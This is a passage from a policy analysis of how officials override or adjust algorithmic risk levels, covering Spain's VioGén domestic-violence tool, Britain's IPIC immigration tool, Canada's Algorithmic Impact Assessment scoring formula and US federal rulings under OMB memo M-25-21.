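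If a unit lacks the staff for these measures, its officers must record the problem in VioGén and tell someone who can assign more staff. The record shows the shortage, which lowering the risk level would have hidden.

### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

After either form, an officer may raise the risk level if signs that the form does not capture show that the woman needs more protection. The protocol's rules provide only for increases, so the natural reading is that officers cannot lower the level, although no sentence expressly forbids it. Under one definition, officers can modify the result, and another passage allows them to disagree with it, provided that they follow those rules. Eticas described the same restriction under the previous protocol, so the current one, in force since 30 June 2025, did not change it.

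Requiring a sign of risk from outside the form prevents the double counting that was so common in American probation. It also means that an officer who thinks the form gives too little weight to something it already covers cannot raise the level on that basis. The clauses on increases require neither a supervisor's approval nor a written reason, so officers can raise a level quickly, but a later reviewer has little to examine.

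A good argument for the one-way rule is that missing information usually lowers the score. Officers with too many cases also have a motive to lower levels, since that reduces their work. The drawback is that police may assign patrols to a woman who does not need them while another goes without. In Spain this problem is limited to a short period, because a reassessment (VPER) can lower an extreme level within three days and a high one within a week.

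A risk level can still fall without an override, as Fowler Oldfield's did at NatWest. The score changes if an officer answers the questions differently. Officers may redo the first VPR for up to 72 hours, until the police report goes to court, and only the last version goes into the report. This helps when a woman in shock remembers more the next day, but the judge will not see an earlier, higher result. Later, police send a VPER result to the judge and prosecutor only if the level has risen, so a court may not learn that a woman's protection has been reduced.

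The most visible change of 2025 was the removal of the lowest of five levels, "no apreciado", which meant that police had detected no particular risk. In 2021 it covered 45% of active cases. The ministry concluded that the name was inaccurate because some women rated at this level later suffered serious attacks. Statistics from the Ministerio del Interior (2025) to 31 October 2025 use the four remaining levels. "Low" is a more accurate name, but women at the low level still receive mostly advice and contact. The change also makes it hard to compare the share of low-risk cases before and after June 2025.

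### How often officers raise a level

The best-known figure on overrides in VioGén comes from a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Eticas credits the figure to Zurita Bayona. The ministry revised the protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025, so the study describes officers who used an earlier form.

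In 2024, officials again put the share at about 95%, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The article gives no supporting data, so the number may be a new measurement or the 2014 figure repeated.

Eticas concludes from the 95% that officers are deferring to the software. That may be true, but the figure could be just as high if officers checked every case carefully and the form was usually right. To find out which explanation is correct, the ministry would have to give a sample of unchanged cases to experienced assessors who had not seen the score. There is reason to suspect that heavy workloads keep officers from always checking. Eticas cites research from 2020 in which officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer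 is responsible for more than 100 victims.

### When the first level is too low

Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in a flat outside Madrid on 11 January 2022. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer completed VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the result. Her husband spent the night in custody and went free the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, 32, to death and killed himself.

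A ban on lowering the risk level could not help Hemid, because nobody wanted to lower hers. Such a rule keeps a high level in place, but a woman whose first level is too low depends on an officer who knows something the form does not show and acts on it. Hemid's neighbours had heard her screams and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but The New York Times found that police had interviewed neither group. Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. The police have not released her assessment, so nobody outside the force can tell whether more answers would have raised her level to medium.

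Hemid obtained a restraining order within days, but her family and friends said that her husband largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her home. Her brother-in-law asked her court-appointed lawyer for help, and said he was told that the police would do nothing because her risk score was low. A breach of the order should have led to a new assessment, so a low score can go uncorrected if it discourages people from reporting breaches.

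Judges were supposed to be a second check on the police risk level and could have questioned it, but in two cases they relied on it. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" risk and her husband's clean record. Her husband had punched and choked her, and about a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to measure the risk properly and protect her. In 2018 another judge let a father keep seeing his two young daughters, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. The father killed them both seven months later.

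To correct low scores, the 2019 form added a second calculation, of the danger that an attack will be lethal, which can raise the risk level without any action by the officer. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled under the new form. An automatic increase does not depend on an officer having time to consider the case, but it uses the same answers as the first calculation. Hemid was assessed after this change, and the result was still low.

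### When police must assess again

The shorter intervals at higher levels send officers where the danger seems greatest, but they also leave a wrongly low level in place longest. In 2022 the interval for low-risk cases was 60 days, and Hemid died after about 49.

The 2025 protocol has a stricter rule for the first VPER. At medium risk and above, police must complete it once a court has decided on protective measures, and no later than 15 days after the VPR. The same applies to a low-risk woman if the court orders measures, as it did for Hemid. Under this rule, police would have had to assess her again about five weeks before her death.

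Some events require an assessment before the next date:

- After a new complaint or a breach of a court order, police complete a new VPR.
- When new information about the woman, the man or their circumstances could affect the risk, they complete a VPER.
- They also complete a VPER if a judge or prosecutor asks for one, unless the request concerns a possible new attack, which calls for a VPR.

The protocol also lets police close a case at any risk level for reasons that may later cease to apply, such as the man being in prison and unable to reach the woman. Police then end active protection without claiming that the score was wrong, but they must record the reason and inform the court. When he leaves prison, they reassess the case and reopen it if the result is medium or higher or if court measures are still in force. The reassessment happens only if the police learn of his release.

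Officers have more discretion when closing a low-risk case. If no court measures are in force, an officer may close the case after concluding that the conditions for another attack are absent. Police must have spoken to the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the court refused measures. If her risk level was medium or higher at any time in the past three months, they must first supervise the case for at least three more months. They then need a low VPER result and, where possible, an interview with her.

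A further rule covers cases of "special relevance", in which a particular combination of answers points to very serious or lethal violence. At medium or high risk, police must wait at least seven days before the first VPER reassessment, so that the level does not fall sharply during the most dangerous period. If a later assessment removes the warning, VioGén still shows officers that the case once had it. These delays prevent both the software and officers from lowering the level too early, whereas a ban on downward overrides restricts only officers.

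### What the deaths can and cannot show

In 2014 El Mundo published a leaked judicial document about 15 women killed that year who had previously reported the man who killed them. Fourteen had been rated at low or "non-specific" risk. The New York Times reviewed judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022 and found that 55 of the 98 women killed had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ministry counts 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment but declined to disclose their risk levels.

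Neither count includes the women at the same levels who survived. In 2015 about 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, so if a woman's level were unrelated to her risk of being killed, about 14 of 15 victims would be at those levels, which is the number in the leaked document. The larger count looks better for VioGén, because 55 of the 98 victims were at the two lowest levels and 81 to 92 would be expected there by chance, given that the share of active cases at those levels was 94% in 2015 and 83% in 2024. The comparison is rough, since active cases include women whose level has fallen since their first assessment. It suggests that the levels contain some information about homicide, even though more than half of the victims were at the two lowest.

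A full table of risk levels and deaths could still mislead because, as with supervision in probation, protection may have prevented some killings. The ministry also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

Homicide is also too rare to predict well. By the ministry's figures, about three in 10,000 of the women (0.03%) were later killed. If 17% were at medium risk or above, that group would contain 1,700 of every 10,000 women. Even if it included all three victims, the other 1,697 would not have been killed.

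Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who advises VioGén, therefore wants people to judge the system by how well it predicts new assaults. López Ossorio's team reported in 2017 that VioGén's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.80, a range that includes the AUCs of both versions of the Allegheny tool. According to the ministry, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported being harmed again. These two levels are at least in the right order. But by the threshold in the first section, a 14% chance of another attack justifies low protection only if a missed attack is less than about six times as bad as unneeded protection, and many people would consider it worse than that.

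VioGén cannot help a woman unless someone has reported her as a victim. Of the 990 women killed by a partner or former partner since 2007, 743 never had a score.

### The Eticas audit and the replies to critics

Eticas criticised the ministry for a lack of transparency and independent oversight. Most studies of VioGén were by researchers who had helped to develop it or had ties to the ministry or the police. Eticas had approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit, which the ministry never accepted. Eticas then audited VioGén from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse.

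More than 80% of the 31 women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Others found the questions ambiguous or did not know what VioGén was. About a third never learned their risk level. These accounts are good evidence of how an interview can go wrong, but they don't show how often it produces a wrong score, because an officer may still record the right answer to a question the woman found confusing. The sample was also limited to women from one support network and four regions.

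The audit's homicide figures have a different weakness. Without the ministry's cooperation, Eticas had no access to VioGén's data, so it used public records of 126 women killed after an earlier police report. It counted a case as a false negative if the woman had received no protection. But a court can refuse protection to a woman whom VioGén rated high risk, so the figures show what the authorities as a whole did, not whether the score was right.

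In response to similar criticism, the ministry told The New York Times that it was an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had helped to reduce violence against women. López Ossorio, one of the developers, said that there would be more killings without it. According to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40% to 15% of cases. Both may be right, but the fall does not prove that VioGén helped, because Spain also changed its laws and policing in those years. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group impossible for legal and ethical reasons. An outside audit could work without one by comparing scores with later attacks in the existing records, but as of 2024 the government had refused to make the algorithm available for such an audit.

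The 2025 protocol addresses some of the women's complaints. Police must tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, in a form that leaves legal proof. If her level is low, knowing the reasons lets her say what is missing. Police should also interview her in private and, as far as possible, without a time limit.

### IPIC: a written reason only for disagreement

Britain's Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool makes one direction easier in a different way. It recommends cases for immigration decisions or enforcement, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Like a bail judge, an official who rejects a recommendation departs from the tool's advice without changing a risk score.

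The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents on IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the data protection regulator. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The group's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) includes redacted copies of the manuals for caseworkers and managers.

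The Home Office told the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that the IPIC tool suggests what action officials could consider next by applying business rules, which include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions. The stated aim is to save staff time searching for the next case. This account supports the view that officials make the decisions, but it doesn't answer the complaint that agreeing with the tool takes less work than disagreeing.

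The Home Office also refused to list the decisions on which IPIC makes recommendations, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system. Privacy International replies that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how it reaches the recommendation. This is fair, because a person who learns that IPIC can recommend deportation still does not know which facts lead to that recommendation.

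The Spanish and British rules favour one direction for different reasons. In Spain, an officer may depart from the score only to give a woman more protection, which reflects a judgement that too little protection is a worse mistake than too much. In Britain, officials using IPIC must write an explanation only when they reject its recommendation, whatever the effect on the person, so accepting a recommendation to deport someone takes less work than rejecting it.

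A hypothetical caseworker has 48 recommendations to handle in an eight-hour day, or ten minutes for each. Twelve are wrong, and she needs five minutes to explain each rejection in writing. Explaining all twelve takes an hour, in which she could have handled six more cases. If her manager counts only completed cases, she does better by accepting doubtful recommendations.

The burden also falls on officials who notice errors in the data. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records showed the wrong name, photograph or legal status.

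Supervisors in Allegheny and judges in Kentucky also had to explain their disagreements, yet they still departed from recommendations often. But neither case shows how often they would have disagreed without that duty, or whether the disagreements it discouraged were good ones. Supervisors and judges also have more authority than a caseworker with a daily target.

An experiment could separate these effects. The Home Office could add test cases with known errors to the queue and randomly assign caseworkers to one of three rules: explain only rejected recommendations, explain every decision, or explain nothing. If the first group missed more errors than the third, the duty to explain would be discouraging justified rejections. If it missed fewer, writing a reason would be making caseworkers think. The second group would show whether requiring a reason for every decision keeps that benefit without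 favouring acceptance.

Explanations for rejections can reveal faults in the tool, so the Home Office should not drop the duty to give them. It could instead require a short reason for whichever decision has the more serious consequences for the person, and leave both decisions open to change for the same length of time. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to The New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. For IPIC, that would mean showing officials the file before the recommendation. This would take more time per case, so the Home Office could begin with deportations, where a mistake is hardest to undo.

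## Canada's scored questionnaire for government AI: lowering the score by formula

Canadian federal departments assess an AI system by answering a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and a formula turns their answers into a risk level. If the system has enough safeguards, the formula applies a fixed reduction to the score. Departments may not override the resulting level in either direction. But they still use judgement in choosing their answers, and a changed answer is harder to notice than an override.

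The AIA is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has been in force since April 2019. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples such as deciding who may enter Canada, who qualifies for a benefit and whom to hire. The Secretariat sets administrative rules for federal departments and maintains the questionnaire.

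### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (dated 28 May 2026). The risk answers add up to the raw impact score, and the safeguard answers add up to the mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
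| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards (data quality, procedural fairness, privacy) | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The software then works out a "current score":

- mitigation below 80% of its maximum: current score = raw impact score
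- mitigation at 80% or above: current score = raw impact score × 0.85

A department needs at least 62 of the 77 points to get the discount, because 80% of 77 is 61.6. The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% is Level III (high) and 76% or more is Level IV (very high). The government revised the directive and the questionnaire in June 2025 but kept the 80% threshold and the 15% discount.

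The level determines what the department must do before and after launch. The main duties below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
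| Explanation | General, published | Also individual, after a refusal | Also individual, after a refusal | Also individual, after a refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. In November 2024 the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed keeping these duties. It also proposed requiring an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, to approve systems at Levels I and II. According to the 2026 page, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

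### When the discount changes the level

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the discount. One recommends whether to grant a benefit and has a raw score of 90. The other screens permit applications and has a raw score of 110.

| System | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| Benefit | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
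| Permit | 110 | 62 | 93.5 | 55% | III |

One more mitigation point takes 13.5 points off the benefit system's score, so the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the launch. With the same safeguards, the permit system stays at Level III because its raw score is too far above the boundary.

The discount is 15% of the score, so it takes more points off higher scores. The next table shows the raw scores at which the discount lowers the level. It leaves out scores that fall between two published percentages, such as 25.4%.

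| Change of level | Raw scores affected | Share of the possible scores at the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| IV to III | 129 to 149 | About half |
| III to II | 87 to 99 | About a third |
| II to I | 44 to 49 | About a seventh |

The discount can lower a system's level from a wider range of scores at Level IV than at any other level, even though the directive expects irreversible effects there. By the threshold in the first section, this is the wrong way round if a miss does more harm at higher levels. The drop from IV to III is less harmful than it could be, because a human must still make the final decision at Level III.

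The all-or-nothing threshold sensibly prevents a department from getting a lower level for two or three easy safeguards. A gradual discount would remove the jump at 62 points, but it would also reward weak protection. The more serious problem is that the safeguards need not address the risk that produced the score. A department could earn its last few points by removing names from data and then let a system refuse benefits without a human decision, even though better privacy does not make a wrong refusal less likely.

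Departments can also earn points towards the discount for some safeguards that are compulsory. For example, the mitigation questions cover how clients can challenge a decision, but the directive already requires departments to offer any applicable recourse, whatever the level. The Secretariat could reserve the discount for measures beyond the legal minimum, and require at least some of them to address the largest risks in the assessment.

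### No override, but answers can change

According to the 2026 page, only a new AIA with updated information about the project can change a level. A department does not lower the level by carrying out the duties attached to it.

Canada's formula is more consistent but less flexible than the discretionary override in the United States, where agencies can make a written determination about an individual system. Two Canadian departments that give the same answers get the same level, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. The published results show the raw, mitigation and current scores separately, so readers can see whether mitigation lowered the score.

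The lack of an upward override is harder to defend. A system that gets every available point for its impact and for the type of decision it makes has 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. It needs at least 27 more points from the other four areas to be clearly at Level III, or 42 more if it earns the discount. Many systems that use personal data would probably get the 27 points, but a simple system with grave effects might not. Canada could add a policy override, like those in Ohio, that puts any system with a very high impact on rights or health at Level III or above.

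Departments rate much of that impact themselves. Under the revised questions in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), they choose between little to no, moderate, high and very high impact on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests. They also judge how long the effects will last and whether they can be reversed. They must explain each rating in writing, so readers can examine their reasons.

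The instructions for these explanations could lead to double counting. Departments must describe the "mitigations in place" when they explain most ratings, so a team might rate the impact on health as moderate because it has good safeguards, and then claim mitigation points for the same safeguards. American probation officers double counted in the opposite direction when they raised levels for facts already in the score. The Secretariat could prevent departments from double counting by telling them to rate the impact as if the safeguards had failed.

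Small changes in these ratings can move a project to a lower level. With the discount, a hypothetical project with a raw score of 102 has a current score of 86.7, or 51.3%, which puts it at Level III. If the team lowers a few ratings and the raw score falls to 99, the current score is 84.15, or 49.8%, which puts the project at Level II. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but a change from "high" to "moderate" impact on dignity rests on judgement, so it needs the same approval as an override.

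The software makes such changes easy to try. The previous online version, Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the scores and can be used "as many times as you need". The code is also public, and Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js* explains that some answers carry weights. This helps a team see which design changes would reduce risk and lets outsiders check the calculation. It also lets a team find out which answers would bring its score below a boundary. This is not evidence that departments choose their answers that way, but a rule against overrides would not prevent it.

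A department can also get a lower score when it does not know an answer, because the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for protection it cannot confirm, but on questions about risk, a team that never investigates a danger may get a lower score than one that finds it. The 2025 questions add an "unsure" option, which departments must explain, on whether the data represent the system's clients and whether they contain biases. The Secretariat could go further and give an unknown risk the highest score until the department finds the answer.

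### Who checks the answers, and what the public can see

The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or another official named by the deputy head, must complete the AIA. In its 2024 review the Secretariat proposed that this person also approve it before publication, and the 2026 page lists approval among a department's duties when it updates an assessment. This makes a named senior official accountable, but that official also runs the programme that would use the system and may gain from a lower level, much as NatWest's manager gained from keeping a valued client.

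Outside experts are a more independent check. The 2024 proposals would have them review the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system itself. But only projects at Level II or higher need a peer review, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. If wrong answers put a project at Level I, the department does not have to get the review that might have caught the errors.

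A model for managing work on Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, was rated Level I, the lowest level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, so it received no discount, though a discount could not have lowered its level. The assessment lists no required peer review or notice to clients. It says officers recalculate a client's file if the client makes an inquiry. That safeguard works only for clients who know to ask, and a notice would have helped inform them. The low rating may well be right, but the rules did not require anyone outside government to check it.

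The Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions. Departments should be ready to show evidence for their answers on request, and privacy officials should review each AIA before publication. The 2024 proposals added a summary of how the system meets the directive, to be approved by the responsible official and sent to the Secretariat before launch. The evidence behind an answer is more useful than a summary for finding out whether the answer is wrong. The Secretariat could request that evidence from a random sample of Level I projects, just as a bank needs to check some risk levels that nobody changed.

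Departments must publish the final AIA results on the government's open data portal in English and French before the system goes into use. The government has since used AIAs, among other sources, to assemble an early version of a public register of its AI systems, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Publication gives researchers and affected groups a chance to challenge an answer, a chance that NatWest customers and people on probation did not have.

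A department should complete the AIA when design begins and again before launch, and publish the second version as the final result. If a project drops from Level III to Level II between the two versions, however, the final result need not show the drop. The department may have improved the system or only changed its ratings. Publishing both versions, with a reason for every answer that now scores lower, would let readers tell which happened and give departments an audit trail like the one an override should leave.

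It is hard to judge how reliably departments answer the questionnaire because the available evidence is indirect. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted during an earlier review asked for stronger oversight and for better AIAs that were easier to find. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* also describes a guide that the Secretariat wrote to improve "the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses". Both suggest that quality was a concern, but neither shows how many levels were wrong. The Secretariat could test this by having two teams assess the same system separately. If the teams often reached different levels, using the same formula would not be enough to make the levels reliable.

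Enforcement is mostly internal. The 2023 directive lets the Treasury Board respond to violations with any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows. In a French-language legal article that uses the directive as its example, Mabkhout argues that government directives are not truly legally binding. Someone refused a benefit by a system that was assigned too low a level may therefore find it easier to challenge the refusal than the level.

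### When a department must assess the system again

Departments must review, approve and update a published AIA on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. The scheduled reviews are fairly new; the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) required an update only after such a change. For older projects, the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a significant modification to a system developed or bought after 1 April 2020 calls for a new AIA and possibly further safeguards.

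The directive sets no interval for these reviews. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that serve many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or are at Level III or IV. This is a reasonable use of staff time, but as with the Spanish police timetable, a system whose level is wrongly low may wait longer for the review that could correct it. A maximum interval for every system would limit that delay.

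Using the benefit system for a new group of applicants would be a change of scope, but it is less clear that losing a safeguard would count. If the system relies on exactly 62 mitigation points and the department stops checking its data for bias, the mitigation score may fall below the threshold. The system would then belong at Level III, although it still does the same job for the same people. A scheduled review should eventually reveal the loss, but until then the score reduction outlasts the facts that justified it, like an override in Salv's software. The department should reassess the system whenever a safeguard that earned points ends.

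Problems in use could also trigger a reassessment. The 2024 proposals would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff override the system's decisions about clients, and use these records to correct faults. They do not require a new AIA when such problems recur. If officials keep reversing a system's refusals, the team should reconsider its earlier answers about the harm the system can do.

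A new assessment can also change a system's level when the system itself has not changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the scoring method has changed over time. New questions may therefore lower a project's level, much as Fowler Oldfield's rating fell during NatWest's recalculation. To check whether the new questions caused a drop, the department could score the old answers under the new version where the questions still match. If the level falls but the system has not changed, someone should approve the lower level before the department removes any safeguards.

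## US federal agencies: AI uses presumed high-impact but ruled not to be

Unlike Canadian departments, which cannot override an AI system's risk level, US federal agencies can lower it if an official puts the decision in writing. The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The memorandum's risk rules do not cover the intelligence agencies or AI in national security systems.

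### A starting level that comes from a list

The memo has only two risk levels. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

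- test the AI before launch
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the person accepting the risk signs
- monitor the AI for harm
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

If the agency does not follow them, it must stop using the AI. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.

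A rule sets the starting level, without a questionnaire or model. The memo lists 15 categories of use presumed to be high-impact, including law enforcement risk assessments of individuals, patient diagnosis, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, and the screening of job applicants. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact can rule it out in writing.

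A ruling that a listed use is not high-impact is like a downward override of a score, because a person uses their own judgement to replace a high level with a lower one, and safeguards no longer apply. (EU law has a comparable exemption for listed systems.) But the list takes account of much less than a score does. It is based only on the AI's purpose, so it will include harmless tools, such as one that corrects the spelling in a parole report. Officials will therefore probably have good reasons to depart from the list fairly often, and a large number of rulings is not in itself a sign of abuse.

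OMB can also change the list of uses presumed high-impact. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares M-25-21 with the Biden administration's memo of March 2024, which it replaced. It finds that OMB kept most of the structure but dropped voting infrastructure and a wide variety of education uses from the list. These uses can still meet the definition of high-impact, but an agency no longer needs a written ruling to treat them as not high-impact.

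### Who signs, and who can reverse the decision

Under the memo, "an appropriate agency official" makes the ruling and notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The memo does not define "appropriate", but it encourages agencies to give decisions about AI risk to whoever is accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. The official who decides that a use is not high-impact may therefore be the one who most wants it to go ahead. NatWest's relationship manager had a similar conflict of interest.

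The chief AI officer does not have to approve the ruling. The officer must keep a central record of such rulings and give them to OMB on request, and may decide at any time that a use is high-impact. This power can only add uses to the high-impact category, which suits a rule meant to protect people. But the officer has no duty to use it, and is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The Department of the Interior (2025) describes tracking AI uses and overseeing the high-impact ones as a key responsibility of its chief AI officer. Once an official rules that a use is not high-impact, it is no longer among those the officer oversees most closely.

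High-impact uses need an independent review before anyone accepts the risk, but an agency can remove this requirement by ruling that a use is not high-impact, and no independent review of that ruling is required. Canada has a similar gap at its lowest level. The memo also gives the public no right to challenge a ruling.

A ruling that a use is not high-impact has no expiry date. The memo has a good definition of a reassessment trigger, which it calls a "significant modification". This is a change to the AI or its context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies must plan to reassess high-impact uses after such a change, but for rulings the memo requires only a report to OMB. Its table of actions requires this report every year and within 30 days of a significant modification, while its main text requires it only on request. An agency could therefore report an old ruling without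 checking whether it still holds.

### Why a waiver is harder to get

An agency can also ask its chief AI officer to waive one or more of the minimum practices for a high-impact use. A waiver is a form of risk acceptance rather than an override, because the use remains high-impact.

| | Ruling that a use is not high-impact | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Removes all seven minimum practices | Removes only the practices it names |
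| Who decides | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision |
| Ground | The use does not meet the definition | The practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Renewal | None | The chief AI officer must certify it every year |
| After a change | No duty to reconsider | The chief AI officer must reassess it |
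| Public record | Summary and justification | Summary and justification |

Dropping one safeguard therefore requires a decision by a more senior official than dropping all seven does. An agency that finds an appeals process too burdensome has a reason to argue that the use was never high-impact, even if a waiver would be more honest.

Agencies have hardly used waivers. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, describes the Department of Energy as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver excuses a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

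### What the 2025 inventory shows

Every year agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, and OMB combines the inventories in a file on GitHub. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which takes its counts from that file, gives 3,611 uses for 2025. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact and another 110 presumed high-impact but determined not to be, so they ruled out about one in five of these 555 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the same total and high-impact count.

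The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made more than half of these rulings. DHS listed 46 among its active uses in January 2026, along with 51 uses it labelled high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, HHS ruled out 13 uses and kept only two as high-impact. All other agencies made about 51 rulings. DHS therefore ruled out 47% of its presumed high-impact uses and HHS ruled out 87%, while other agencies ruled out only about 12%. The last figure is approximate because the DHS count leaves out retired uses.

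Agencies probably treat more than 110 listed uses as ordinary. The memo's list covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official can argue that a tool with less influence was never on the list. The use is then labeled simply "not high-impact", which in practice may need no explanation. In its *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, for example, the Federal Reserve Board entered "n/a" in the justification column for the uses it labeled this way. One of them transcribes police body camera recordings and blurs faces in them. Staff check the results, so the label may well be right.

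HHS also gave the plain label to a planned tool that would do "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. A year earlier it had put the same tool in one of the Biden administration's two categories for riskier AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting".

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched just over 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had placed in the riskier categories in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Only eight uses moved to a higher risk category. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, such as software that helps FBI field offices sort threats.

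OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies remove identification numbers from their public inventories, which can make these comparisons harder. If an agency also renames a use, an outsider may be unable to tell whether its risk level fell.

### Four stated reasons

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to extract information from records such as warrants and criminal histories. DHS ruled it not high-impact because "its outputs are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals. Anyone with access to the tool can check the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. Officers can use an address to choose which home to visit, even if they may not use it to choose whom to look for. DHS's reasoning would be stronger if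 it explained how officers confirm an address before acting on it.

A refugee office at HHS uses another Palantir tool to read notices about children whom border officials have separated from their parents. HHS called the tool safety-impacting in 2024 but ruled in 2025 that it was not high-impact, because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices". Staff used to track this information "manually and inconsistently", so the tool may well make the children safer. That is a good reason to use it, but it does not show that the output has little influence. If staff search the extracted data instead of reading the notices, they may never see a detail about a parent that the software missed.

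The same office receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children who have left its care, and it lacks the staff to read them promptly. In 2024 HHS described a safety-impacting tool that would recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry in 2025 describes only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete, and HHS ruled that this use was not high-impact. The inventory does not show whether HHS removed the ranking or only changed the description. Removing it would be a strong reason for the lower level, because a ranking determines which child gets attention first, but changing only the description would leave the risk the same.

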